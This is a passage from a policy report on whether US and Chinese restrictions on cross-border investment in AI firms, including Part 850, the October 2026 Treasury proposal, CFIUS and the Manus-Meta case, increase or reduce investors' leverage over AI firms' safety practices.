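# Does restricting cross-border investment in AI firms raise or lower safety leverage?

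## What is safety leverage, and how could an investor have it?

Cross-border investment in AI means buying a stake in an AI firm in another country. Governments can limit it through outbound rules, which restrict their own investors' deals abroad, or inbound screening, which lets them review foreign investment in firms at home. Since January 2025 the United States has barred its investors from many deals with Chinese AI firms, on national security grounds. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency told three leading Chinese AI firms to get clearance before accepting American capital. Investors are among the few outsiders who can sometimes influence how an AI firm handles the dangers of its technology, so these restrictions may change how much of that influence exists.

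In May 2026 Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was looking for $1 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, as Lazarus reported in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026). If an American venture fund had been offered a tenth of that round and bought it, the fund would have paid $100 million for roughly half a percent of the company. By late July investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion, so the stake would have nearly doubled on paper. Moonshot would have gained the cash and perhaps also managerial expertise, talent networks and strategic access, which The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* lists among the things that come with American money.

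The fund would have had to get past the US rule, and Moonshot would have needed permission from Beijing. The US rule may soon get stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), a proposal of 22 October would prohibit US investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system.

In this case, a ban would probably remove little money. Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion in its next round and closed it at $3.5 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). A ban would also remove the fund's chance to question the firm. Before investing $100 million, a careful fund could have asked how Moonshot tests its models for dangerous abilities, and who inside the firm can copy the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and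 needs to run. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and developers anywhere can now download, alter and host it. An owner of half a percent could hardly have stopped the release, but it might have seen the test results first, whereas a fund barred by law from investing has no standing to ask for them.

### Influencing a firm and slowing it down

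Safety leverage is an outside party's ability to change how an AI firm tests, secures, releases or discloses its systems. That party can be an investor, a government, a customer or an insurer. Denial, by contrast, means slowing the growth of a firm's capabilities by withholding money, know-how or inputs, whether or not the firm's conduct changes. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, quote the think-tank fellow Craig Singleton on the reasoning behind denial: capital "can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can."

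Denial and leverage are easy to confuse because both can make the world safer, but they can move in opposite directions. If a ban delays Moonshot's next model by six months, and Moonshot then tests and releases it exactly as it would have anyway, the ban has achieved denial without leverage. The delay may still be useful if someone uses the six months well. If the American fund instead invests and gets Moonshot to let outside testers try each model before release, leverage rises, but Moonshot can also build faster. A ban can also fail to achieve either if other investors replace the money and the one who cared about testing is gone. A government can gain leverage from a restriction if it offers to lift it in exchange for better conduct, but an unconditional ban includes no such offer.

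The definition covers the ability to influence a firm, whatever the intent. A director who can persuade a board to delay a release can also persuade it to hurry, and an investor who wants a quick return has some reason to want that. So besides showing that an investor had power over a firm, one has to ask whether the investor used it, and in which direction.

### What different investors get for their money

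How much an investor can do depends on the kind of stake it holds. The usual pattern is as follows, though contracts vary a lot.

| Form of investment | What the investor holds | Usual rights |
|---|---|---|
| Venture stake | Preferred shares in a private firm | A board seat for the largest backers, an observer seat or regular accounts for others; vetoes over a few major steps, such as a sale of the firm |
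| Corporate venture capital | The same kind of shares, held by an operating company | As above, often alongside a contract to supply computing power, data or customers |
| Limited partnership interest | A share in a fund, which in turn holds the stake | Reports from the fund's manager; normally no say over the firms in the fund |
| Listed shares | Shares bought on a stock exchange | Votes at shareholder meetings, a right to propose resolutions above some threshold, public filings |
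| Acquisition | The whole firm, or a controlling share | Power to appoint managers and set policy |

A director votes on budgets and can help remove a chief executive. An observer attends the same meetings and usually reads the same papers, but has no vote. Directors generally owe their duties to the company, so even a director chosen by an investor is not simply that investor's agent.

The lead investor has the most influence in a funding round. It negotiates the price and terms and usually writes the largest outside cheque, and the other participants mostly sign what it has agreed. When the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG took part, according to MergerLinks (2025). Of these investors, Benchmark was the best placed to write a testing requirement into the deal. Passive shareholders, such as index funds,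 have the least influence. An index fund owns a company because the company is in the index, negotiates nothing when it buys, and can't easily sell.

Investors do not always get rights in return for their money. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI developer, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026 in its first outside funding round. Anonymous sources described the terms to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*, but Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* notes that the agency could not verify them. According to those sources, investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, got no votes and may not sell for five years. The exception was a state AI fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, kept its votes and was exempt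 from the five-year restriction. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* puts the fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan. Tencent reportedly put in ten times as much and got neither a vote nor a board seat, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), which also describes the state fund's vote as one on matters of computing power. That would make the exception a narrow one. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan personally, reportedly to keep control of the firm (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). DeepSeek has not published the terms of its next round, but in November Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found the new investors listed in a partnership again.

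If those reports are right, a rule that kept American funds out of DeepSeek's first round didn't deprive them of votes, because DeepSeek wasn't offering private investors any. The leverage a ban destroys depends on what the firm would otherwise have conceded, and a firm with eager backers doesn't have to concede much.

Limited partners are one step further from the AI firm, because they deal with the fund's manager instead. American pension funds and endowments have been major backers of venture funds that focus on China, according to Pakistan Today's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). When a manager is raising money, they can bargain for reports or for a list of things the fund won't buy. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the US outbound rule as producing a "pressure chain" that starts with institutional allocators. That pressure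 concerns legal compliance, but it suggests that investors can pass demands down through fund managers, and they might be able to do the same with safety demands. However, some Chinese managers now run parallel funds that let American backers stay in permitted sectors and opt out of restricted ones, according to Bloomberg's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026). An American endowment in such a fund no longer has even an indirect connection to the AI firms.

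Listed shares may be the form of investment that remains legal. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot is considering a listing of up to $5 billion with Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank among its banks, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026). Wiseman and Tang report that the Treasury's proposal would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American asset manager might therefore be free to hold Moonshot's listed shares even if the law kept American venture funds off its board.

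Shareholdings could in principle give institutional investors leverage over safety. Asset managers hold 65% of shares in the US stock market and 59% in Britain's, according to OECD's *How are institutional investors shaping capital markets and why does it matter?* (2026), and when a few institutions hold that many votes, company managers have to listen to them. But these institutions may not try to use their influence. OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* describes a marked shift towards index-based strategies, and Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) found the largest US asset managers "noticeably silent" on how they use their position over AI, with no public framework for reducing AI risks in their portfolios. Majority Action campaigns for more active shareholders, so it has a stake in that finding, but anyone can check whether a public framework exists.

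An acquisition gives an investor the most control. Meta agreed to buy Manus in 2025 for more than $2 billion, and as owner it could have applied its own testing and release rules to everything Manus made. It would also have acquired the technology and staff. Governments are most likely to block this kind of deal, as Chinese regulators did with Manus, so the investments that remain tend to be those that give the investor little say.

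### Four routes from money to conduct

An investor who dislikes what a firm is doing can use what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, pressing for change from inside, or exit, selling its stake. Voice suits practices that a board has to decide on, above all testing before release. A director can ask the board to hold a model back until outside testers have had a few weeks with it. An investor could find other changes to ask for in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies against a checklist. One developer's policy scored 10% for external auditors, because it mentioned outside experts but no auditors, and 0% for a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. A board could fix both by a vote, with no new research.

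Exit works through the price and supply of capital. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds can refuse their money to frontier AI firms much as parliaments once refused it to kings. The threat should work best on a visible decision the firm hasn't made yet, such as whether to release a model's weights openly. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall them, so the investor's departure can't reverse the release. The firm also has to need the money, and the investor has to be able to leave, which DeepSeek's backers can't do for five years. A legal ban also forces exit, but it removes every investor from the country that imposes it whatever the firm does, so the firm can't win them back by behaving better and has no reason to try.

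Conditional investment is investment that an investor makes or maintains only if the firm meets stated terms of conduct. A fund might pay half its investment at signing and half when an independent assessor confirms that only a short list of employees can access the model weights. Weight security suits conditional investment because an assessor can check it, whereas a term like "develop AI responsibly" would be unenforceable. The investor also has to be the one setting the terms and have a remedy if the firm breaches them. In DeepSeek's funding round, by contrast, the firm set terms for its investors.

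Access to information is the earliest route, because it starts before a deal is signed. During due diligence, the inspection that investors carry out before a deal, they can examine a firm's risk management, development cycles and cybersecurity, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that such scrutiny helps to set norms of transparency. After the deal, an investor's information rights could cover incident reporting, such as a duty to tell major shareholders within days when someone steals a model or an AI agent does serious damage. Knowing about an incident does not prevent the next one, and the public may never hear of it because investors usually sign confidentiality agreements. But the other three routes all depend on information, since an investor can't object to something it doesn't know about. Investors also give firms information. An experienced fund that inspects a startup's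 security will often tell it how to improve, and may pass on other useful knowledge. When an investment causes know-how to pass between investor and firm, or between their countries, this is called a knowledge spillover, and the US rules exist partly to prevent it.

### Two claims to test

People who favour restriction claim that cutting financial ties slows risky capabilities, which is a claim about denial. It gains support if restricted firms raise less money, or train weaker or later models, than similar firms that kept their foreign investors, or if they stop receiving know-how when those investors leave. It loses support if replacement capital, meaning money from other sources, fills the gap at little cost. Moonshot's oversubscribed round counts against the claim, but only weakly, because nobody knows what Moonshot would have raised or built if American funds had been free to join. The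 United States also restricts the chips that Chinese firms can buy, so when a model arrives late, it is hard to tell whether the firm was short of chips or capital.

Critics of restriction claim that it reduces safety leverage by removing a channel of influence. The best evidence for this claim would be a firm that changed how it tests, secures, releases or discloses its systems because a foreign investor pressed it to, then reversed the change after the investor left. Investors who had board seats and never raised safety would count against the claim. So would firms that refuse to grant investors any rights, as DeepSeek reportedly did, and firms whose conduct stays the same when their investors change.

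If both claims are true, a government that restricts investment gains delay but loses influence. If only the claim about denial is true, restriction does little harm to safety. If only the claim about influence is true, the government loses influence without gaining any delay.

There is very little direct evidence, which would require records of AI firms' safety practices before and after a change of investors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews, and it still describes the field as paying little attention to what investors can do. Its participants came mostly from teams that deal with listed companies, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot were private when they made the decisions relevant here. Most of the remaining evidence is by analogy, from sanctions, divestment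 campaigns and shareholder pressure in other industries. How well it applies to AI firms depends on whether they need their foreign investors as much as the firms in those studies needed theirs.

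## What do the United States and its allies restrict?

The rule that restricts a US fund's investment in Moonshot began as Executive Order 14105, which President Biden issued on 9 August 2023. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a "country of concern" and singled out semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The US Treasury set out the details in its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. Lawyers call these regulations Part 850, after their place in the federal code, and they have been in force since 2 January 2025.

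Part 850 is an outbound investment rule with two tiers. Investors may make notifiable transactions but have to report them to the Treasury, and they may not make prohibited transactions at all. The rule binds American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and it makes them responsible for foreign companies they control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, the Treasury does not review deals case by case, so investors have to work out for themselves which tier a deal falls into. Without such reviews, the Treasury has no opportunity to exert safety leverage by approving a deal on condition that the Chinese firm lets outsiders test its models.

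The programme at first rested on presidential emergency powers, so a later president could have ended it without Congress. Congress put it into statute on 18 December 2025 by enacting the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defence bill. The act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. It also required the Treasury to write new regulations, and Covington (2025) read the act as leaving the department some flexibility in reconciling the statute with Part 850.

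The Treasury used that flexibility on 22 October 2026, when it proposed a stricter rule in *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December 2026. The act gave the Treasury 450 days to finish, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), so the final rule is due by 13 March 2027. Part 850 applies in the meantime, and the new rule would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). An American fund that already owns part of a Chinese AI firm should therefore be able to keep its shares and votes. But it probably couldn't buy into the next funding round, since that would be a new transaction, and its share of the firm would shrink as others invested.

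### How the two versions sort AI deals

Part 850 sorts AI deals by what the Chinese firm's systems are for and by how much computing power the firm used to train them. Regulators count that computing power in arithmetic operations and use it as a rough measure of a model's capability. The October proposal drops both distinctions.

| What the Chinese firm develops | Part 850, in force now | October 2026 proposal |
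|---|---|---|
| An AI system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or which the firm intends for such use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An AI system with training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An AI system with training compute above 10²⁴ operations, using mainly biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An AI system designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other uses | Notifiable | Prohibited |
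| An AI system that the firm intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| An AI system with training compute above 10²³ operations that meets none of the tests for a prohibition | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Any other AI system | Unrestricted | Prohibited |

A deal that would otherwise be notifiable also becomes prohibited if the Chinese firm is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. The proposal would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) notes that the prohibition would apply even if only an affiliate or subsidiary of the firm were on that list. This matters less for AI developers, since the proposal would prohibit investment in all of them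 anyway.

The proposal refers to a "super intelligence system", or "SI system", instead of an "AI system" because President Trump renamed AI as super intelligence in an executive order of 29 September (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). The definition is much broader than the name, which suggests something far beyond present models. According to Rhodium Group, it covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. A Shenzhen startup with a warehouse robot would fall under the same ban as DeepSeek.

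### One deal under both rules

Suppose again that an American fund had paid $100 million for about half a percent of Moonshot in May 2026. Part 850 would cover the purchase because the shares are private and Moonshot is a Chinese AI developer. If Moonshot was on none of the blacklists and did not intend its models for armies or intelligence services, the tier would depend on training compute.

A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. (Parameters are the model's weights, and in a model like Kimi only some of them are active at once.) For Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, the company gave figures of 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

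6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is thirty times the level at which investors must report a deal and a bit under a third of the level at which the deal is prohibited. Moonshot made the next version, K2.5, by training K2's base model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the total training compute to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If these figures are right, the fund could have bought its shares as long as it notified the Treasury within 30 days of closing.

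But Moonshot published Kimi K3 at the end of July, so it was presumably already training the model in May. If K3 took the firm past 10²⁵ operations, the investment was illegal. The fund would have had to ask about this, because under Part 850 investors can plead ignorance only if they made a reasonable and diligent inquiry before buying.

The October proposal would have barred the fund from investing in Moonshot solely because Moonshot develops an AI system.

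The flat ban is simpler, but it would end a small flow of information. Part 850 gives American investors a legal reason to ask a Chinese developer how much compute it uses and what it intends its systems for, and a developer that wants the money has a reason to answer. These questions are close to the subject of safety testing, and an investor who is already asking them could easily add a few more.

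The proposal would affect individuals too. An American partner at a Singapore fund already cannot direct any deal that would be prohibited for an American firm. With every AI deal in the prohibited tier, that partner would presumably have to recuse themselves from all of the fund's Chinese AI investments. Rhodium Group says American executives at foreign companies would have to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct, and expects this to complicate recusals. The rule may therefore keep Americans out of investment decisions even where foreign money replaces American money.

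The proposal would also cover more companies, including any firm whose management a Chinese person or body can direct, by contract or otherwise. Coverage would be based on where a firm does its main business rather than where it is registered. Rhodium Group thinks the aim is to prevent another case like Manus, whose move to Singapore made it hard for the Treasury to justify reviewing Benchmark's investment.

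### What the exceptions let through

Investors may still buy shares on a stock exchange. Part 850 exempts listed securities, index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, and the October proposal would keep an exemption for stock purchases. In December 2025 the Treasury issued seven more answers to common questions about what the exemption covers. McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP’s publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026) is a guide to them. Under Part 850, the exemption covers only investors who get no more than standard minority shareholder protections. Under this rule, an asset manager can buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong and vote them like any other shareholder, but it would lose the exemption if it negotiated a board seat as part of the purchase.

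An exception also covers limited partners who commit no more than $2 million to the fund, or whose fund manager promises in a binding contract not to use their money for a prohibited or notifiable deal. Most large institutions commit far more than $2 million, so in practice they need the promise. Some Chinese managers now run parallel funds, which are one way to keep that promise.

The treatment of small deals is less clear. Wiseman and Tang report that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000, which suggests that smaller deals of every kind would be exempt, but reports disagree on whether the exemption would cover deals in the prohibited tier. The answer hardly matters for leverage over the leading developers, since $50,000 would have bought less than 0.0003% of Moonshot at its May valuation of $18 billion. The exemption could matter for an angel investor in a company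 with five employees.

The Treasury can also exempt a deal that it finds to be in the national interest, a power already in the 2024 draft (Blank Rome, 2024). The exemption is meant for exceptional cases, and the Treasury considers factors such as supply chains and American technological leadership. Because the Treasury can attach binding conditions to an exemption, this is the one place in the outbound rule where something like conditional investment could fit. A future Treasury could in principle let an American fund invest in a Chinese developer on condition that the fund secured outside testing of the developer's models, but that would require a very different view of the national interest from the present one.

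### A hundred notifications and one fine

The US Treasury says it received about 100 notifications of AI and semiconductor deals in the programme's first 21 months, or roughly five a month, from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. The number could be low because the rule scared investors away, because many had already left China for other reasons, or because some didn't report. The Treasury seems to take non-reporting seriously, since it says it is closely monitoring deals that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported.

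One such deal led to the first penalty. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai firm that develops AI for robots. Amidi is the parent of the organisation behind Plug and Play, a well-known startup accelerator. The investment was legal, but Amidi failed to report it and the Treasury fined it $200,000, as *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports. The Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

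The fine was more than twice the investment, a fairly clear warning that small deals can also be penalized. Under the October proposal, Amidi would have had to stop its fund from investing, not just report the deal, because Noematrix's robots would count as SI systems and the deal was above $50,000.

### What the rule is for

In the COINS Act, Congress said it wanted to stop American investment from benefiting a foreign adversary's "military modernization efforts, surveillance states, and human rights abuses", wording that the US Treasury repeats. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of adversaries using American money "to develop critical technologies that threaten U.S. national security".

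AI safety is not among these aims. The proposal's statement of purpose does not mention accidents, loss of control over AI systems, or how developers test and release their models. Parts of the rules do overlap with what safety researchers worry about. Part 850 sets a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, and it specifically covers tools for penetration testing (breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses). The case for adding biotechnology cites the proliferation of biological weapons. In each instance, though, the concern is who gets the technology. The rules treat a Chinese developer the same whether it puts every model through months of outside testing or does no testing at all.

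The European Union's AI Act uses the same computing threshold as the US rule, but it imposes duties on developers instead of banning investment. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. In this report's terms, the EU rule is a form of safety leverage and the US rule is a form of denial.

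### The argument from intangible benefits

Supporters of the rule argue that even if Chinese AI firms can raise all the money they want at home, they can't easily replace an American fund's contacts or its experience of building technology companies. Executive Order 14105 was concerned with what comes with the money: standing and prominence, help with management, access to investors, talented people and markets, and an easier time raising the next round. The US Treasury calls these "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments and that help companies succeed".

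The exceptions follow from the same reasoning. Latham & Watkins' *US Treasury Dept Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, on the 2024 draft, explains that the Treasury proposed to exempt deals that would not generally bring such benefits. A pension fund that holds an index fund may keep its shares because it does not advise the Chinese companies in the index, but a venture partner who takes a board seat and works regularly with the founder may not invest.

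This makes the rule a reasonably well-targeted form of denial, provided that the help is valuable and hard to get elsewhere. It also means that the rule falls hardest on the investors with the most safety leverage. A partner who can introduce a founder to a good head of engineering can also press the founder to hire a head of security, while an index fund can do little of either. The legal distinction between investors who offer help and those who offer only money is therefore nearly the same as the distinction between investors with influence and those without it. The larger the intangible benefits, the more the rule denies the firm, but the more influence it probably gives up. American investors who are close enough to a firm to make it much more capable are probably also close enough to affect how it behaves, although they might never try.

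The exception for listed shares might let American asset managers buy shares in Moonshot if it lists in Hong Kong. If Moonshot is short of cash for computing power, the exception would provide much of what the ban on venture investment denies it. The rule makes sense only if investors' help matters more than their money, and that isn't obvious for a company whose biggest cost is compute.

### Supporters and critics of the October proposal

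The case for a flat ban begins with the weakness of compute thresholds. Any fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep getting more ability from the same training compute. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations today may be more capable than one well above that threshold was two years ago. Firms can also be vague about their compute, and an outside investor has few ways to check. Rhodium Group reads the proposal as a recognition that the technology is moving too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. End-use tests have a similar problem, since the same model can summarise medical records or intercepted messages. A flat ban avoids the need for either kind of test.

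Supporters also value the signal the proposal sends. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Wiseman and Tang that it shows markets that "Washington is tracking where U.S. capital is flowing". Companies that took Trump's deal-making with Beijing as permission to partner with Chinese AI firms now have reason to reconsider.

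Critics mostly complain about the rule's cost and reach. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expects it to "require more substantial compliance programs", though he didn't mean this as a criticism. Rhodium Group reports concerns that the rules make American staff a liability for international firms and favor foreign competitors who face no such limits. In biotechnology, for example, American drug companies could lose access to Chinese research that European ones could still buy.

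Neither side has said much about the AI counterpart to that last complaint, which is that the foreign investors who replace the Americans may care more or less about safety than the Americans did. The proposal's supporters could fairly reply that nobody has shown American venture funds pressing Chinese developers on safety. A flat ban also makes no exception for companies that pose little of the risk it is meant to address, such as warehouse-robot startups, and American investors who leave those companies lose whatever influence they had there too.

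### The older ban on listed shares

A separate, older American measure does stop some purchases on stock exchanges. In November 2020 President Trump issued Executive Order 13959, which barred Americans from investing in the publicly traded securities of companies that the Pentagon had tied to the Chinese military. President Biden rewrote it in June 2021 with Executive Order 14032, which gave the Treasury control of the list and extended it to makers of surveillance technology. The new list, called the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, began with 59 companies. In December 2021 the Treasury added SenseTime, a facial-recognition firm that was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong.

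Under the ban, Americans may not buy the shares or bonds of companies listed by name, or funds that hold them. They have a year from the date of listing to sell any they already own. The order does not require them to sell, but after that year they need the Treasury's permission to do so. An institution that kept its shares could then vote at the annual meeting but could not threaten to sell.

The outbound rule decides whether Americans can invest in a private AI developer such as DeepSeek. For a publicly traded developer such as MiniMax, that depends mainly on whether the Treasury has put the company on the military-industrial list. A publicly traded firm that wants to keep American shareholders therefore has a reason to stay off the list, which could in theory give the US government some influence over the firm's conduct. But that influence would cover only work for the army or the surveillance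 state, because how carefully a firm tests or releases a dangerous model doesn't affect whether it is on the list.

### Foreign money in American AI firms

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies. The Treasury chairs this inter-agency committee, which can negotiate conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of that year let it also review minority stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

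A minority stake falls within this wider reach if it gives the foreign investor access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in substantive decisions about the technology or data. Nearly the same rights would let an investor influence how an AI firm tests and releases its models. Like the outbound rule, then, the inbound rule is much easier on foreigners who want only a financial return than on those who want influence. This may well improve safety for the United States, because a foreign state with influence over an American laboratory could use it to ask for model weights or a faster release.

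Chinese investors get the closest scrutiny. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that incorporating in Delaware does not help them, because CFIUS treats an American company as foreign if foreign nationals control it. In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the Trump administration called for tighter limits on Chinese investment in American technology, including AI, and for making it easier for allies to invest.

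US policy on Gulf money has changed more. In 2023 CFIUS reportedly made a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian startup that designs AI chips. Gulf funds have since become major backers of American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The Treasury is now working on a faster route for repeat investors and asked for public views on it in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The 2025 policy ties faster treatment to an investor's distance from America's adversaries, above all China. Gulf funds can therefore earn better access by changing their conduct, an option the outbound rule does not give Chinese firms.

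CFIUS can also approve a deal subject to a mitigation agreement, which the outbound programme cannot do. Such an agreement might deny the foreign investor access to source code or require an American security officer. CFIUS monitors compliance and can fine violators. The conditions protect technology from the investor and do not usually address the risks that the technology itself poses. But a government that wanted to require safety testing in exchange for access to capital could adapt this existing system.

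### Europe and Britain

America's allies have done much less to restrict outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. It asked them for a full report by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding, and its purpose is to gather information before deciding whether Europe needs a rule. Member states screen inbound investment under their own laws, and many are reluctant to give up power over national security, which makes a common outbound ban hard to agree on.

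Britain has relied on its National Security and Investment Act of 2021, which mainly screens inbound investment. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in certain AI fields. The act can also cover some deals abroad, if the foreign company does business in Britain or supplies customers there, or if a British firm puts technology into a foreign joint venture. Ministers can block such a deal or attach conditions to it. Unlike the US Treasury's proposed rules, the act contains no standing ban on investment in Chinese AI firms.

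A London or Paris fund may therefore be able to replace an American fund that has to give up its place in a Chinese AI firm's funding round, if Beijing allows it. That weakens American denial, but it may preserve a channel of influence. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use the economic security clauses in its trade deals to press its trading partners to align their rules with its own. If Washington succeeds, denial will become more effective, but fewer investors from countries with their own AI safety institutes will have standing to question a Chinese developer.

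## What does China restrict, and is the channel still open?

A foreign fund also needs Beijing's consent, which used to be fairly easy to get. For years Chinese officials encouraged the country's most ambitious firms to look for partners and money abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. They became much stricter in 2026, largely because of the company Manus.

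### The Manus case

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. Chinese state media celebrated the firm as the next DeepSeek. A month later Benchmark led the $75 million round at a $500 million valuation, and the US Treasury opened an inquiry into whether the investment broke the outbound rule. The Treasury's first penalty under that rule went to Amidi, so it had not publicly fined Benchmark by October 2026.

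In July 2025 Manus moved its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. Caixin's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scruntinize Overseas Investment* (2026) reports that the move followed political pressure in the United States. If so, American hostility to the investment helped push the company out of China, and its departure was part of what later angered Beijing.

Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025, after the startup's annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Many people in the industry first saw the deal as a model for Chinese startups with global ambitions, but Chinese academics complained that China had lost a valuable asset to the United States. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry began a review in January. In March the Financial Times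 reported that China had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to unwind the deal in a single sentence that gave no reasons. Meta had maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), and had already integrated Manus into its operations.

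Meta complied anyway. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product. The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to the same report. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) described a $2 billion buyback by early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition. By September its original founders were running it again, according to *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026).

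On 8 October Butterfly Effect said it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Benchmark was not among the named investors. The company has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong in 2027 or later. It is unclear how much Meta got back, or whether the founders are allowed to travel again.

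In eighteen months, Manus went from having an American lead investor, to having an American owner, to raising a round led by Chinese firms. There is no public sign that Benchmark or Meta changed how Manus tested or released its agents, which limits what the case can show about whether foreign investors affect safety. The company now offers an app called Cue that gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets, with spending limits that the user sets. If Meta had still owned the firm, it could have demanded stricter limits or more testing first, but outsiders don't know whether it would have.

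The case is also poor evidence on denial. Manus's annualised revenue reportedly reached about $500 million by June 2026, five times what it was when Meta bought the company, so the order didn't cripple the business. But most of that growth came while Meta owned Manus, and Meta may have contributed to it.

### How the order reached a Singapore company

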